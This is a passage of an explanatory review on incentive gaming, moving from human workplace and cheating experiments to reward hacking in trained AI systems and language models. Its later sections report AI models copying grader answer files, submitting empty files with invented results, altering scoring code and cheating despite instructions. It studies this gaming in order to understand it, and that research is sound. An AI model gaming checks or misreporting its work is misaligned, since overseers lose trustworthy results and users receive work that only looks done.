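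The online results are also some evidence against another explanation, that the warehouse workers had noticed the ratchet but were too conscientious to exploit it. Many of them slowed down online when the scheme was simple. This isn't decisive, because nobody needed the online clicks, whereas customers were waiting for the warehouse orders. But Abeler and colleagues could also compare behaviour in both places for 79 people who had been in the second trial and then had the complex scheme online. Those who showed more signs of having spotted the ratchet online had also slowed down in the warehouse, by about 6 per cent, when it paid them to, while the others had not. The figure is rough with so few people, but it suggests that the workers differed mostly in whether they noticed the ratchet.

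In this setting, people who reasoned better gamed more. The result probably also applies to other schemes where the loophole is hard to find. We can infer little from it about the help desk technician, who needs no special insight to see that easy tickets are quicker. Careful thinkers will probably game less where the goal is harder to keep in mind than the measure, as in surrogation.

The result also doesn't show that everyone who exploits a loophole found it by reasoning. A warehouse worker might slow down in his fourth week because he is tired, or because an older colleague told him not to wear himself out. High scorers on the reflection test may also differ from low scorers in other ways, such as how much they care about a clicking task. The test shows that noticing this loophole takes skill, but we'd need other evidence to tell whether a particular worker noticed it.

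### Who gains from the mistake?

The workers' mistake protected the firm's scheme. Abeler and colleagues estimate that even the smallest rational response would have eliminated about half the gain in output from the bonus. The mistake cost each worker the equivalent of at least 6 per cent of an average weekly bonus.

These workers might not have been better off if everyone had understood the scheme, because the firm could then have changed it. Under many of the assumptions that Abeler and colleagues tried, the firm's best response would have been to set targets so high that nobody earned a bonus, which would have removed any reason to hold back. Some workers may therefore have gained from the shared confusion, although each of them would individually have done better to understand the scheme.

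A designer can also make gaming harder without relying on agents' errors. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, presents a theoretical model in which the principal deliberately leaves the agent uncertain how much each of two tasks will count. A risk-averse technician who knows that his bonus will depend on either ticket numbers or user ratings, but not which, will work at both. He understands the scheme, and balancing his effort is his best response to it. The warehouse firm's protection was more fragile, because one worker who understood the ratchet could have explained it to the rest.

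In other workplaces, inattention reduces the employer's output. Englmaier, Roider and Sunde (2014), in *The Role of Communication of Performance Schemes*, ran an experiment at a large European lettuce farm. Each harvest team had a manager whose pay depended on a daily rate per lettuce, with deductions and prizes for quality. The managers had worked there for several years on average and learned the day's rate before every shift. For one month, the farm's quality inspectors also reminded five of the ten managers of the rate and posted it on their harvesting machines, but the pay scheme stayed the same.

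The reminded managers' teams harvested 3.3 to 3.8 per cent more than they otherwise would have, and the managers earned 4.0 to 4.4 per cent more. The managers had moved more workers to cutting, the most demanding job. Quality seems to have fallen slightly, though the change was not statistically significant. If the fall was real, paying more attention to the incentive produced the trade-off that the multitask model predicts. But only five managers were reminded, so a good month for one or two of them could account for much of the result. The managers may also have taken the reminder to mean that the farm now cared more about quantity, although Englmaier and colleagues think a simple lapse of attention fits the evidence better.

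The way a company presents a bonus can also do harm. Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, randomly varied whether 294 car dealerships received sales bonuses in advance, to be returned if they missed their targets, or afterwards. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that paying in advance did substantial harm. A dealer who cared only about his final payout would have had little reason to behave differently, so the simplest model of a rational agent doesn't fully explain this result either.

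### Gaming that follows the money

There is good evidence outside experiments that gaming responds to incentives. Much of this evidence comes from publicly funded job training, where the government wants people to find lasting work but rewards agencies for results it can count.

Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that agencies reported their results strategically to get larger awards. They also found that this reporting affected the training itself and harmed the programme's true goal.

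In *Curbing Creamskimming*, Courty, Kim and Marschke used data from a large federal programme in which the reward for serving particular groups changed for reasons outside the case workers' control. When the reward for a group rose, case workers enrolled more people from it. The extra recruits performed worse than the group's earlier ones, as one would expect if the case workers had started with the most promising. This response did some good, because it gave places to people whom the programme might otherwise have passed over.

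Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied employment programmes whose contracts gradually moved from paying partly for results to paying only for results. They compared contracts that had changed with those that had not, and found that providers picked easier clients and gamed the scheme in other ways, though this had little effect on the programmes' outcomes. More of the clients who were already fairly employable seem to have found jobs under the new contracts, but the jobs didn't last any longer.

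Gaming is usually hidden, so researchers can rarely observe it this directly. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke suggest comparing how closely a measure tracks the true goal before and after an organisation begins to reward it. If the link weakens, as it would when technicians start splitting tickets, somebody is probably gaming the measure. They found this pattern in data from a public organisation. But the link would also weaken if the technicians had sincerely come to believe that tickets were what mattered, so the test can detect gaming but can't show whether it involves an error.

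An agency can respond to financial incentives even if few of its staff think about money. The new clerks at Kerr's insurance company learned to pay doubtful claims as an office rule, and didn't need to work out why this suited the people who judged them. Similarly, a case worker may prefer clients with recent work experience because her office taught her to. A manager may have designed the rule to win awards, or the office may have kept it because results were good in the years it was used. Either way, the agency would appear to game the measure skilfully, whatever its case workers understood.

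### Why many people cheat less than would pay

A purely self-interested agent would cheat whenever he expected to gain from it. Cadsby, Song and Tapon tested this in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* with 158 Canadian business and economics students. In each of seven paid rounds, the students had one minute to make as many words as they could from a set of letters. Another student marked each person's words, but participants could overrule the marker, and they reported their own totals for payment. They put their unnamed workbooks into a sealed box. Unknown to them, each student had different letters in a final practice round, which let the experimenters match workbooks to claims without learning who anyone was.

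| Pay scheme | Students who claimed too many words | Students who overruled a correct mark to do so | Average false words per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents a word | 33 per cent | 25 per cent | 1.5 |
| $3.60 for each round with nine or more words | 54 per cent | 46 per cent | 4.3 |
| $3.60 for each round in the top 15 per cent | 32 per cent | 26 per cent | 1.6 |

Students in the three groups found about the same number of real words. Those under the first scheme found 42 on average, worth nearly $17, and their false claims added about 60 cents. One student made 38 of that group's 79 false claims, so the other 51 gained an average of 32 cents each. Claiming two or three extra words a round would have earned each of them $5.60 to $8.40 without arousing suspicion.

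The target led to more cheating partly because a single word could be worth much more. To a student with eight words, a ninth was worth $3.60, nine times the piece rate. Students were also more likely to cheat the closer they were to the target.

Cadsby and colleagues explain this with a model in which a person cheats if the money is worth more to her than avoiding the guilt. Suppose each false word makes a student feel as bad as losing a dollar would. She won't lie for 40 cents. With a target of nine words that pays $3.60, she will lie if she has found eight, because she needs only one false word. She won't if she has found only five, because four false words would feel as bad as losing $4. She feels the same about lying throughout, and she makes the best choice for herself under each scheme.

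The model does not imply that targets always cause more lying. Another student may feel $5 worth of guilt for telling a lie of any size. She would not lie for a $3.60 bonus, but under the piece rate she would gain by claiming 13 false words in a round. Cadsby and colleagues point out that which kind of conscience is more common can't be determined from theory. In their experiment, people like the first student seem to have outnumbered those like the second.

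A taste for honesty is a preference, so acting on it is not an error. The student who reports eight words knows that nine would pay more, and she would still report eight if someone pointed this out. An economist who calls her irrational assumes that she wants only money, but her behaviour is evidence that she doesn't. Many of the warehouse workers, by contrast, changed their behaviour when the scheme made the opportunity obvious.

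A single student's claims can't refute the theory, because some amount of guilt will explain any amount of honesty. But if guilt grows with the number of false words, people should cheat more when they are close to a target, and they did. It would have counted against the theory if students who needed five words had cheated as readily as those who needed one.

Some students probably cheated or reported honestly by mistake. In the target group, about a quarter of the false words that students claimed by overruling the marker earned them nothing, for example because the students still fell short of nine. Some of them may have believed that a word was valid. Others in the experiment may have reported truthfully only because they wrongly imagined a hidden check on small lies, and would have cheated if they had known there was none.

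Varying how often reports are checked helps to separate people who fear getting caught from people who dislike cheating. Cadsby and colleagues describe a field experiment by Nagin and three co-authors at a company whose telephone staff earned commission on the charitable pledges they reported. When the company checked fewer of the pledges, some employees cheated more and others did not. Those who cheated more behaved as the self-interested model predicts. Some of the others may not have noticed the change, but it seems unlikely that all of them missed it.

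## When a trained system exploits its reward, is its behaviour optimal?

We can ask whether a student who gives up a bonus because she dislikes lying, or a warehouse worker who misunderstands his pay because he overlooks the ratchet, chose well by their own standards. A system trained on a reward may not have standards of its own, so we first have to ask whether its behaviour is optimal for the reward its designers wrote.

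In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the *reward function* assigns a number to what happens. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive rewards for bringing a mug closer to the sink and a negative reward for breaking it. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. A policy's *expected return* is the total reward it would earn on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. If each step of delay takes a tenth off a reward, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

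### The block that the system flipped

In 2017, Popov and colleagues described a system that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one but flipped the red block over instead. They had rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face while the robot wasn't touching it, and flipping the block raised that face. The system succeeded by the written reward without doing what its designers wanted.

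Krakovna and colleagues accept both verdicts. Someone testing a learning algorithm should be pleased that it found an unexpected way to earn its reward, but someone who needs stacked blocks has a badly written reward. The same ingenuity produced Move 37, which astonished experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the block-stacking exploit on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions, and say that nobody has an objective way to separate the good ones from the bad. That seems right if we look only at the reward and the behaviour. We call Move 37 creative because AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win and the reward for winning matched that aim.

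The flip may not have been optimal. If the two blocks are the same height, flipping the red block raises its bottom face about as high as stacking it properly would, so the system earned roughly the same reward with much less work. But placing the red block upside down on top of the blue one would have raised that face twice as high. If the robot arm could have done that, the flip was only an easy improvement that the system happened to find.

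Trained systems often settle on policies that are not the best available, even as measured by the proxy. In 2021, researchers tuned the learning process more carefully for Half-Cheetah, a widely used simulation of a two-legged runner, and got a cartwheeling gait that beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. The earlier gaits had therefore been far from optimal. When a trained system exploits its reward, we can usually infer that the exploit earned more reward than the system's previous behaviour, but not that it was optimal.

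### When can a better score mean a worse result?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem a formal definition. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if some change of policy has both of these effects:

proxy return goes up

true return goes down

If no change in policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, the pair is unhackable, and a designer can let the system increase the proxy as much as possible without reducing the true reward.

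Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, the pair of proxy reward and owner's value is hackable, because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic raises its proxy reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the owner's value from 2 to 1. If the proxy reward counts the attic and the bedroom, raising it can't lower the owner's value, even though it leaves out the kitchen. The robot has to clean at least one more of the counted rooms to raise its proxy reward, and that at least offsets the loss from a dirty kitchen.

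Getting the weights wrong can be harmless too. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, but the reward counts each room as 1. Any two rooms are worth more than any single room, so the robot can't increase its reward by switching to a set of rooms that is worth less to the owner. If the kitchen is worth 3, the robot can do this by cleaning the attic and bedroom instead of the kitchen, which raises its reward from 1 to 2 but lowers the value to the owner from 3 to 2.5.

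These safe cases depend on the robot either cleaning a room or not cleaning it. Suppose that it can also choose at random whether to clean a room, and that its reward counts only the attic and bedroom. If it cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on 90 per cent of days, it scores 0.9 on average and its work is worth 1.9 to the owner. If it cleans only the attic, every day, it scores 1 and its work is worth 1. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the robot's score by 0.1 and lowers the value to the owner by 0.9. The same reward that was safe is therefore hackable once the robot can act at random.

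Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the system can choose its actions with any probabilities, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same return. A proxy that ranks all policies correctly isn't really flawed, and one that gives them all the same return is useless.

The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, with the reward function supplying the weights. Unless two reward functions rank every pair of policies the same way, some small shift in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other, and a system that can adjust its probabilities freely can make that shift. A system limited to a finite list of policies may not be able to, because the list may not include the harmful shift. Skalse and colleagues show that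 for any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, at least one imperfect but informative proxy is safe, though the designer still has to find it.

Considering only good policies, on the grounds that a competent system won't end up with a terrible one, doesn't avoid the problem. The set of policies with close to the best possible proxy return still contains policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. So does the set of policies that are almost free of randomness.

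The result shows only that a harmful change exists, so it is less alarming than it sounds. In the ticket-splitting example, a technician who did one unit less real work and split one more unit of tickets would raise the count by 1 and lower the company's value by 1, so the pair is hackable. Yet the manager still did best by paying a small bonus on that count. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition arguably too strict. It treats the two rewards alike, so a dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, even though a robot is unlikely to find that policy and then give it up to wash dishes.

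Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a rival definition in 2025, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) also uses. The definition starts from a reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before training, under which proxy and true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. On this definition, the small ticket bonus causes no hacking if the technician would otherwise do nothing. Whether the Lego case counts as hacking depends on the reference policy, because flipping the block is no worse than leaving it on the table but much worse than stacking it half the time.

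The correlation holds only for situations that the reference policy reaches, and training may lead the system elsewhere, so it offers limited protection. The same problem can arise with a reward model trained on people's judgements. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) shows that such a model can be accurate on average over the data and still produce a policy far worse than the best one, mainly because the policy moves away from the situations in the data. Gibbons warns of a similar problem when a measure is chosen for its past correlation with what one wants.

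### Treating the score as evidence

So far we have assumed that the system only tries to raise its score. Suppose instead that it pursues the true objective and uses the score as evidence of what that objective is. Taking the score at face value would then be a mistake, and a simple calculation shows how large that mistake can be.

An agent has to choose between two options. The true values of options in general follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent sees only a score, which equals the true value plus random noise. The best estimate of the true value is then

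score × 1 ÷ (1 + noise variance)

| | Score | Noise variance | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar option | 2 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| Novel option | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |

The designer has tested options like the familiar one, so its score is fairly reliable. She has never tested anything like the novel option, and most of its high score is probably luck. An agent whose only objective is a high score achieves it by taking the novel option. An agent that serves the true objective should take the familiar option unless the novel one scores more than 8. If it took the novel option because a score of 3 is higher than the familiar option's 2, it would be making an error by its own standard, like the manager who mistakes a survey score for satisfaction.

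The novel option turns out better about 16 per cent of the time. Choosing the familiar one is still right given what the agent knows, just as it is right to refuse a bet at bad odds that might have won.

To reason like this, an agent needs some idea of where the score is unreliable. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the agent infer this from the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps of grass and dirt, and it works. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice had not considered. If it takes the reward function literally, it drives through the lava because the function doesn't penalise it.

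A robot that treats the reward as evidence tries to infer what Alice could have meant by it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by the true objective, in the situations they are thinking of. None of Alice's test maps had lava, so adding a heavy lava penalty to her reward would not have changed the robot's behaviour on them. The robot therefore can't infer from the missing penalty whether she minds lava. It can learn something about her view of grass, because the grass penalty she wrote did change its behaviour.

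In tests on simulated maps, a robot learned from a map of dirt and grass, then crossed one with about 5 per cent lava. Robots that treated the reward as evidence entered the lava less often than robots that maximised it. This held even when the robot had no separate signal for lava and had to work from raw sensor readings, and when two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, with one reporting lava as the target. All the methods did worse when the robot first had to classify every square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes mistook lava for the target.

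These robots planned for the worst of the objectives that Alice might have had, whereas the agent in the table maximises expected value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected value uses only the average of the possible objectives and ignores how much they differ. In the table, the true value of the novel option is also less certain, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 against 0.45, so a cautious agent would be even less inclined to take it. But a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids an unexpected pot of gold, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that such a robot will eventually have to ask its designer. Liu and colleagues' similarly cautious method trains the policy against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation.

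The method also needs a reasonable list of objectives the designer might have. If none of them is close to Alice's true objective, reasoning about her intentions won't help the robot much.

The Lego system had no such list, and its only information about what its designers wanted was the reward. We can't say it misread evidence about their aim, because it wasn't trained to work out what that aim was. If there was a mistake, the designers made it when they wrote the reward.

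### Who is doing the optimising?

Training found the Lego system's way of getting a high reward by trying many actions and keeping those that earned it. The resulting policy may contain nothing that corresponds to reward, so the system need not have wanted a high reward or searched for a way to get one. In the simplest case, a policy is a table that lists an action for every situation. Such a table can be optimal for a reward that it doesn't represent, just as a printed list of chess openings can contain the best moves without stating what counts as a win.

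Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that we should expect something similar from more complicated systems. Reward strengthens whatever tendencies led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's processing at those moments mostly concerns rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens tendencies related to them. If the robot later learns that the button exists, it could press the button itself, but nothing has strengthened a tendency to do that.

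Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing systems that aim at it, just as evolution selected for passing on genes without producing animals that aim at passing them on. People who use contraception are an example. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, then training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things equally. Some theorems do guarantee that a learner will reach the optimal policy, but they require far more exploration than a real system could do, since a robot that had to try every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

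The argument has limits, some of which Turner states himself. It concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, without building a model of the world to plan with. He allows that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, since reward is what the tasks have in common. He also says he hadn't analysed systems that begin as language models. These are now the important case, because a language model is trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts, so it may already have such thoughts for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

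*Physics of RL* (2026) models the point about varied training mathematically. On each attempt, the system either reasons about what the grader will reward or uses methods specific to the task. Training favours whichever approach earns more reward. The outcome depends on which approach works better at first, how quickly each improves, and how far practice on one task carries over to others.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why varied training tasks matter. Suppose the system thinks about the grader on one attempt in a thousand, and this helps enough that each round of training multiplies the odds of its doing so by 1.1. After 73 rounds, it will think about the grader about half the time. If every round uses the same task, the system will probably master that task's own methods first, and thinking about the grader will stop helping. If every round uses a new task, the system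 cannot master any of them, but the habit of thinking about the grader carries over. In this model, that habit can become more common than task-specific methods even if it starts out rarer, as long as the training is varied enough.

This assumes that thinking about the grader helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as other skills do. The second assumption is doubtful, since arithmetic and careful reading also carry over and have nothing to do with graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) similarly argues that keeping track of the grader is a reliable way to earn reward under almost any reward function. Its tests of that idea on a real training run are more relevant to whether correcting the reward removes gaming.

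The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they define their terms differently. For Turner, a reward optimiser reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. *Physics of RL* defines a reward-seeker, roughly, as a system that habitually thinks about earning reward and acts on those thoughts. A student who studies past exam papers to see what examiners like is a reward-seeker by this definition. But she may still want to learn the subject and refuse a forged certificate, in which case she is not a reward optimiser in Turner's sense.

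High reward in training doesn't show what motivates a system. As *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) explains, a system might pursue reward for its own sake, follow a collection of habits that suit different situations, or have an unrelated long-term goal that it serves by scoring well. All three can produce behaviour that training rewards. Similarly, the help desk couldn't infer its three technicians' motives from how they divided their effort, because they divided it identically for different reasons.

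A table of actions can be optimal or not, but it can't misunderstand anything. A system that reasons about its grader can be wrong about what the grader accepts, and one that pursues its designers' aim can be wrong about what they want. It makes sense to ask whether an exploit was a reasonable choice or the system's own mistake only for systems of these kinds.

### Do more capable systems exploit more?

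If exploitation takes skill, better systems should do more of it. In an early test, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained systems on hand-made proxy rewards in a range of simulated environments. Skalse and colleagues report that this led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Sometimes the proxy and true reward rose together for a while, so a designer who checked the system halfway through training would have seen nothing wrong. Then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

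Marklund and colleagues attribute catastrophe to a system's competence, and they prove that limiting its capability by the right amount both averts the catastrophe and produces valuable results. Their theory doesn't show how close current systems are to that limit.

For language models, the most direct evidence comes from Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, who gave 13 models multi-step computing tasks that they could do honestly but that also offered shortcuts. In one task, a model had to pick out certain entries from a large log file. The honest route took about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 looked around the folder, found a file of answers meant for the grader, and copied them in two. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build and test a predictive model. It read the program that checked submissions, saw that the program never opened the model file, and handed in an empty file with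 invented results. (Whether a model that does this knows it is cheating is a separate question.)

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

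The first two rows are the most informative, because the two DeepSeek models share the same architecture and initial training on text. After that, V3 learned mainly from examples of good answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero exploited far more often in all four families of tasks.

Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association and says that it doesn't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. The caution is justified because R1-Zero also lacked the examples that taught V3 how a helpful assistant behaves. The gap may have arisen because reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to exploit, or because those examples taught V3 not to. The breakdown by family is also hard to interpret. Thaman describes ten instances of six steps in each family, so one exploit in those 60 steps would be 1.7 per cent, yet V3's reported rates are between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent.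 The overall gap is far too large to be due to chance, but its exact size deserves little weight. *EvalSafetyGap* calls the comparison suggestive and does not infer any general effect of scale from differences between models.

Other companies' models show a similar pattern. OpenAI's exploit rates rise from 0.9 per cent for GPT-4o to between 6.8 and 11.8 per cent for its four reasoning models, which had much more reinforcement learning. But ability alone explains little. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most tasks and had no recorded exploits on the standard ones, while o3 solved almost as many and exploited often. Across the 13 models, the correlation between tasks solved and exploits is only about 0.26, which could easily be chance with so few models. Thaman counts Anthropic's models as further evidence for the link with reinforcement learning, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet leans more towards reasoning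 than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no exploits. One could equally say that the newer, more successful model exploited less. All 13 models date from 2024 or 2025, so their rates are a poor guide to current systems.

Making the tasks harder had a more consistent effect. Exploit rates rose for every model on harder versions that offered the same shortcuts but needed about twice as many steps to solve honestly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found more hacking on harder tasks for most of the five models it tested. A best response would show this pattern, because a shortcut becomes more attractive when honest work takes more steps. But a model that had failed to find an honest solution might also try anything that looked like progress, without comparing the two routes.

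A more capable model finds the same task easier, so it should have less reason to take a shortcut. Two studies are consistent with this. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents some visible tests and kept others hidden. Strong and weak models did almost equally well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores shrank as general ability rose, though it never disappeared. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and found that the larger ones hacked their reward less. With a better reward, the largest still hacked it 11.9 per cent of the time.

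The gap in *SpecBench* may partly reflect ordinary incompetence. A weak programmer who sincerely tries to write a general solution will often produce one that passes the tests he can see and fails the others. This is gaming in the wide sense, because his score overstates what he has achieved, but it is very different from copying the grader's answers. Stronger models could make fewer of these honest mistakes and still be better at copying the answers.

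Deliberate exploitation seems to require some minimum ability. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that hacking appeared only in models above a certain size, and only once they could predict what the evaluator would accept. Above that size, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families all hacked about half the time. Further training to follow instructions seemed to improve the models' predictions of the evaluator. Safety training partly kept them from acting on what they knew, so a model may be able to exploit a reward without being inclined to.

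Greater ability thus helps a system find shortcuts, but it also makes the task easier to do as intended. Which effect is larger will depend on the task. A better model gains little by cheating on an easy task with an obvious loophole, but it may gain a lot on a task at the limit of what it can do, and companies have strong reasons to give their best models such tasks.

Dharna and colleagues argue that large models trained on internet text still have the old failures and can "supercharge" them. They collected 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour, covering the work of more than 100 researchers. One system sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success. The collection leaves out most staged tests of misconduct, so these surprises mostly arose while researchers were working on something else. It is good evidence that exploitation occurs across many methods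 and tasks, but it can't show that exploitation is becoming more common. People remember and submit the surprising cases, and nobody counted how often systems behaved as intended.

A better test would train copies of one model with different amounts of reinforcement learning and hold everything else fixed. It would also match task difficulty to what each copy could do honestly. Otherwise, a more skilled copy might seem more honest only because it no longer needed the shortcut.

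## Do language models that cheat on tasks misunderstand what was asked?

A language model that submits an empty file with invented results may understand that its user wanted a working program, or it may have thought that passing the check was the whole assignment. The block-stacking system couldn't make that mistake because it had no concept of an assignment, but a language model can usually explain what a user wants.

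Researchers use "reward hacking" for two kinds of behaviour, which *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates. *Misspecified-reward exploitation* is undesired behaviour that training reinforced because the reward function scored it highly. *Task gaming* is cheating on a task stated in the prompt, regardless of what kind of training produced the tendency.

If the reward model used to train a chatbot scores the word "genuinely" more highly than the developers intended, the chatbot will learn to overuse it. It has exploited the training reward, but it hasn't cheated on any task that a user set. A model can also cheat on tasks without having exploited a training reward. Experimenters have made models do this just by training them on documents about reward hacking. Both happen when training rewards a cheat that the model later uses on its users' tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification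 Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code to fit particular tests partly because its training had rewarded this.

A model that cheats in use may still have had a correct training reward. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, an organisation that tests new AI models, points out that models earn no reward for their scores on its tests. METR infers that models which cheat on these tests learned to do so in training, where cheating was rewarded. That is plausible, but a model could also have earned all its training rewards without cheating, by persisting with hard problems until it solved them. The same persistence may lead it to cheat when it later meets a problem it can't solve. This would be *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns the wrong goal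 from a correct reward.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In every pair, the trained model gamed its tasks 32 to 170 per cent more often, so this kind of training probably contributes to task gaming. It could reward exploits or teach a style of reasoning that finds them. The researchers say they can't tell how much each matters in the leading models, whose training they couldn't inspect.

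### METR's study of o3

METR's study was the first detailed test of whether a cheating model had misunderstood its task. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30 per cent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In some cases it found an answer the grader had already computed, and in others it changed how the grader scored its work.

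On RE-Bench the model could read the whole scoring program. METR suggests that this made the program easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of doing so, though the tasks may also have been harder. Part of the gap could come from how METR looked for cheating. On HCAST another model flagged suspicious runs for people to check. On RE-Bench METR's staff investigated suspiciously high scores and, when they found cheating, read every run of that kind of task. This more thorough search probably found cases the other method would have missed, but it is unlikely to explain a 43-fold difference.

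Several results suggest that o3 understood what it was doing. METR showed it one of its own plans to cheat and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. METR also tried adding instructions to a task, such as not to cheat or to solve it in the intended way, but these made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It also planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs in which METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, though METR concedes that the scenario was contrived and that o3 could probably tell. The original instructions seem to have been clear enough for people, since METR knows of only one human test-taker who cheated in a similar way.

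METR ran each version of the prompt 20 times, so it could have missed a moderate effect. A model that cheats in 14 runs out of 20 might have a true cheating rate of about 50 to 85 per cent. But an instruction that cleared up a misunderstanding should have had a large effect.

The same study also contains evidence of confusion. On some tasks, o3 consistently said that its cheating matched the user's wishes. On a task about programming-contest questions, it often wrongly assumed it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but acknowledged that looking for answers that don't exist isn't clearly cheating. In a third task, the instructions allowed only a few basic operations, and models often used forbidden ones. They may have broken the rule to get a better score or just forgotten it, so METR left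 that task out of its count.

METR contrasts o3 with an older system that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. The older system had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played, so it couldn't have known it was doing anything wrong. That excuse doesn't apply to o3 on tasks where it describes the user's intention correctly. METR allows that a model might see METR's tests as a kind of game in which finding unconventional solutions is part of the challenge. That would also be a misunderstanding, but of what the user permits rather than of the task itself.

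### Does disavowing a plan show that the model knew?

The ten "no" answers all concerned a single plan, so they show only that o3 judged that plan consistently. o3 also gave them after it had made the plan, so it may have compared the plan with the user's intention only when METR asked it to. Similarly, a chess player who has just blundered may have known enough to avoid the mistake, but not use that knowledge until somebody asks whether the move was good.

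METR's question may have suggested o3's answer. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models a questionnaire that asks people to choose between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. A sentence about being under pressure raised the models' impatience 2.8-fold in a new conversation, but 12.6-fold if they had already answered the same questions. Ozer and Nti conclude that a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer. METR asked o3 about its plan only once, but a user who asks whether a plan is really what he wanted often suspects that it isn't. However, o3 defended its conduct on other tasks, so it wasn't simply agreeing with an implied accusation. METR could have tested this further by asking the same question about honest plans.

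A model's general statements about cheating are even weaker evidence. Ozer and Nti offered GPT-5.6 Sol a dishonest shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, and it refused every time. When they asked it to imagine having human impulses, it mostly gave moral reasons for refusing. It then cheated in 103 of 120 programming tasks.

The reasoning a model writes before it acts is better evidence of what it took into account. OpenAI ran METR's cheating detector on some of o3's private reasoning, and METR's staff read the flagged passages. They contained much the same plans that the model described openly. But a model can work out a shortcut in detail without considering whether the user would object.

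Researchers can also look at a model's internal activity. *U-Space* (2026) reports that in three models this activity differed between honest answers and answers that gamed a stated measure, even for types of cheating that were new to the method. The experimenters supplied the answers, however, so the result doesn't show what a model registers while it is cheating. Anthropic has gone further in studying whether models notice that they are being tested. It reads a model's internal states and has a judge decide whether they connect to a concrete choice the model made (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Awareness of being tested was connected to such a choice in 43 per cent of the company's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. Researchers could use the same method to look for awareness that the user would disapprove of cheating.

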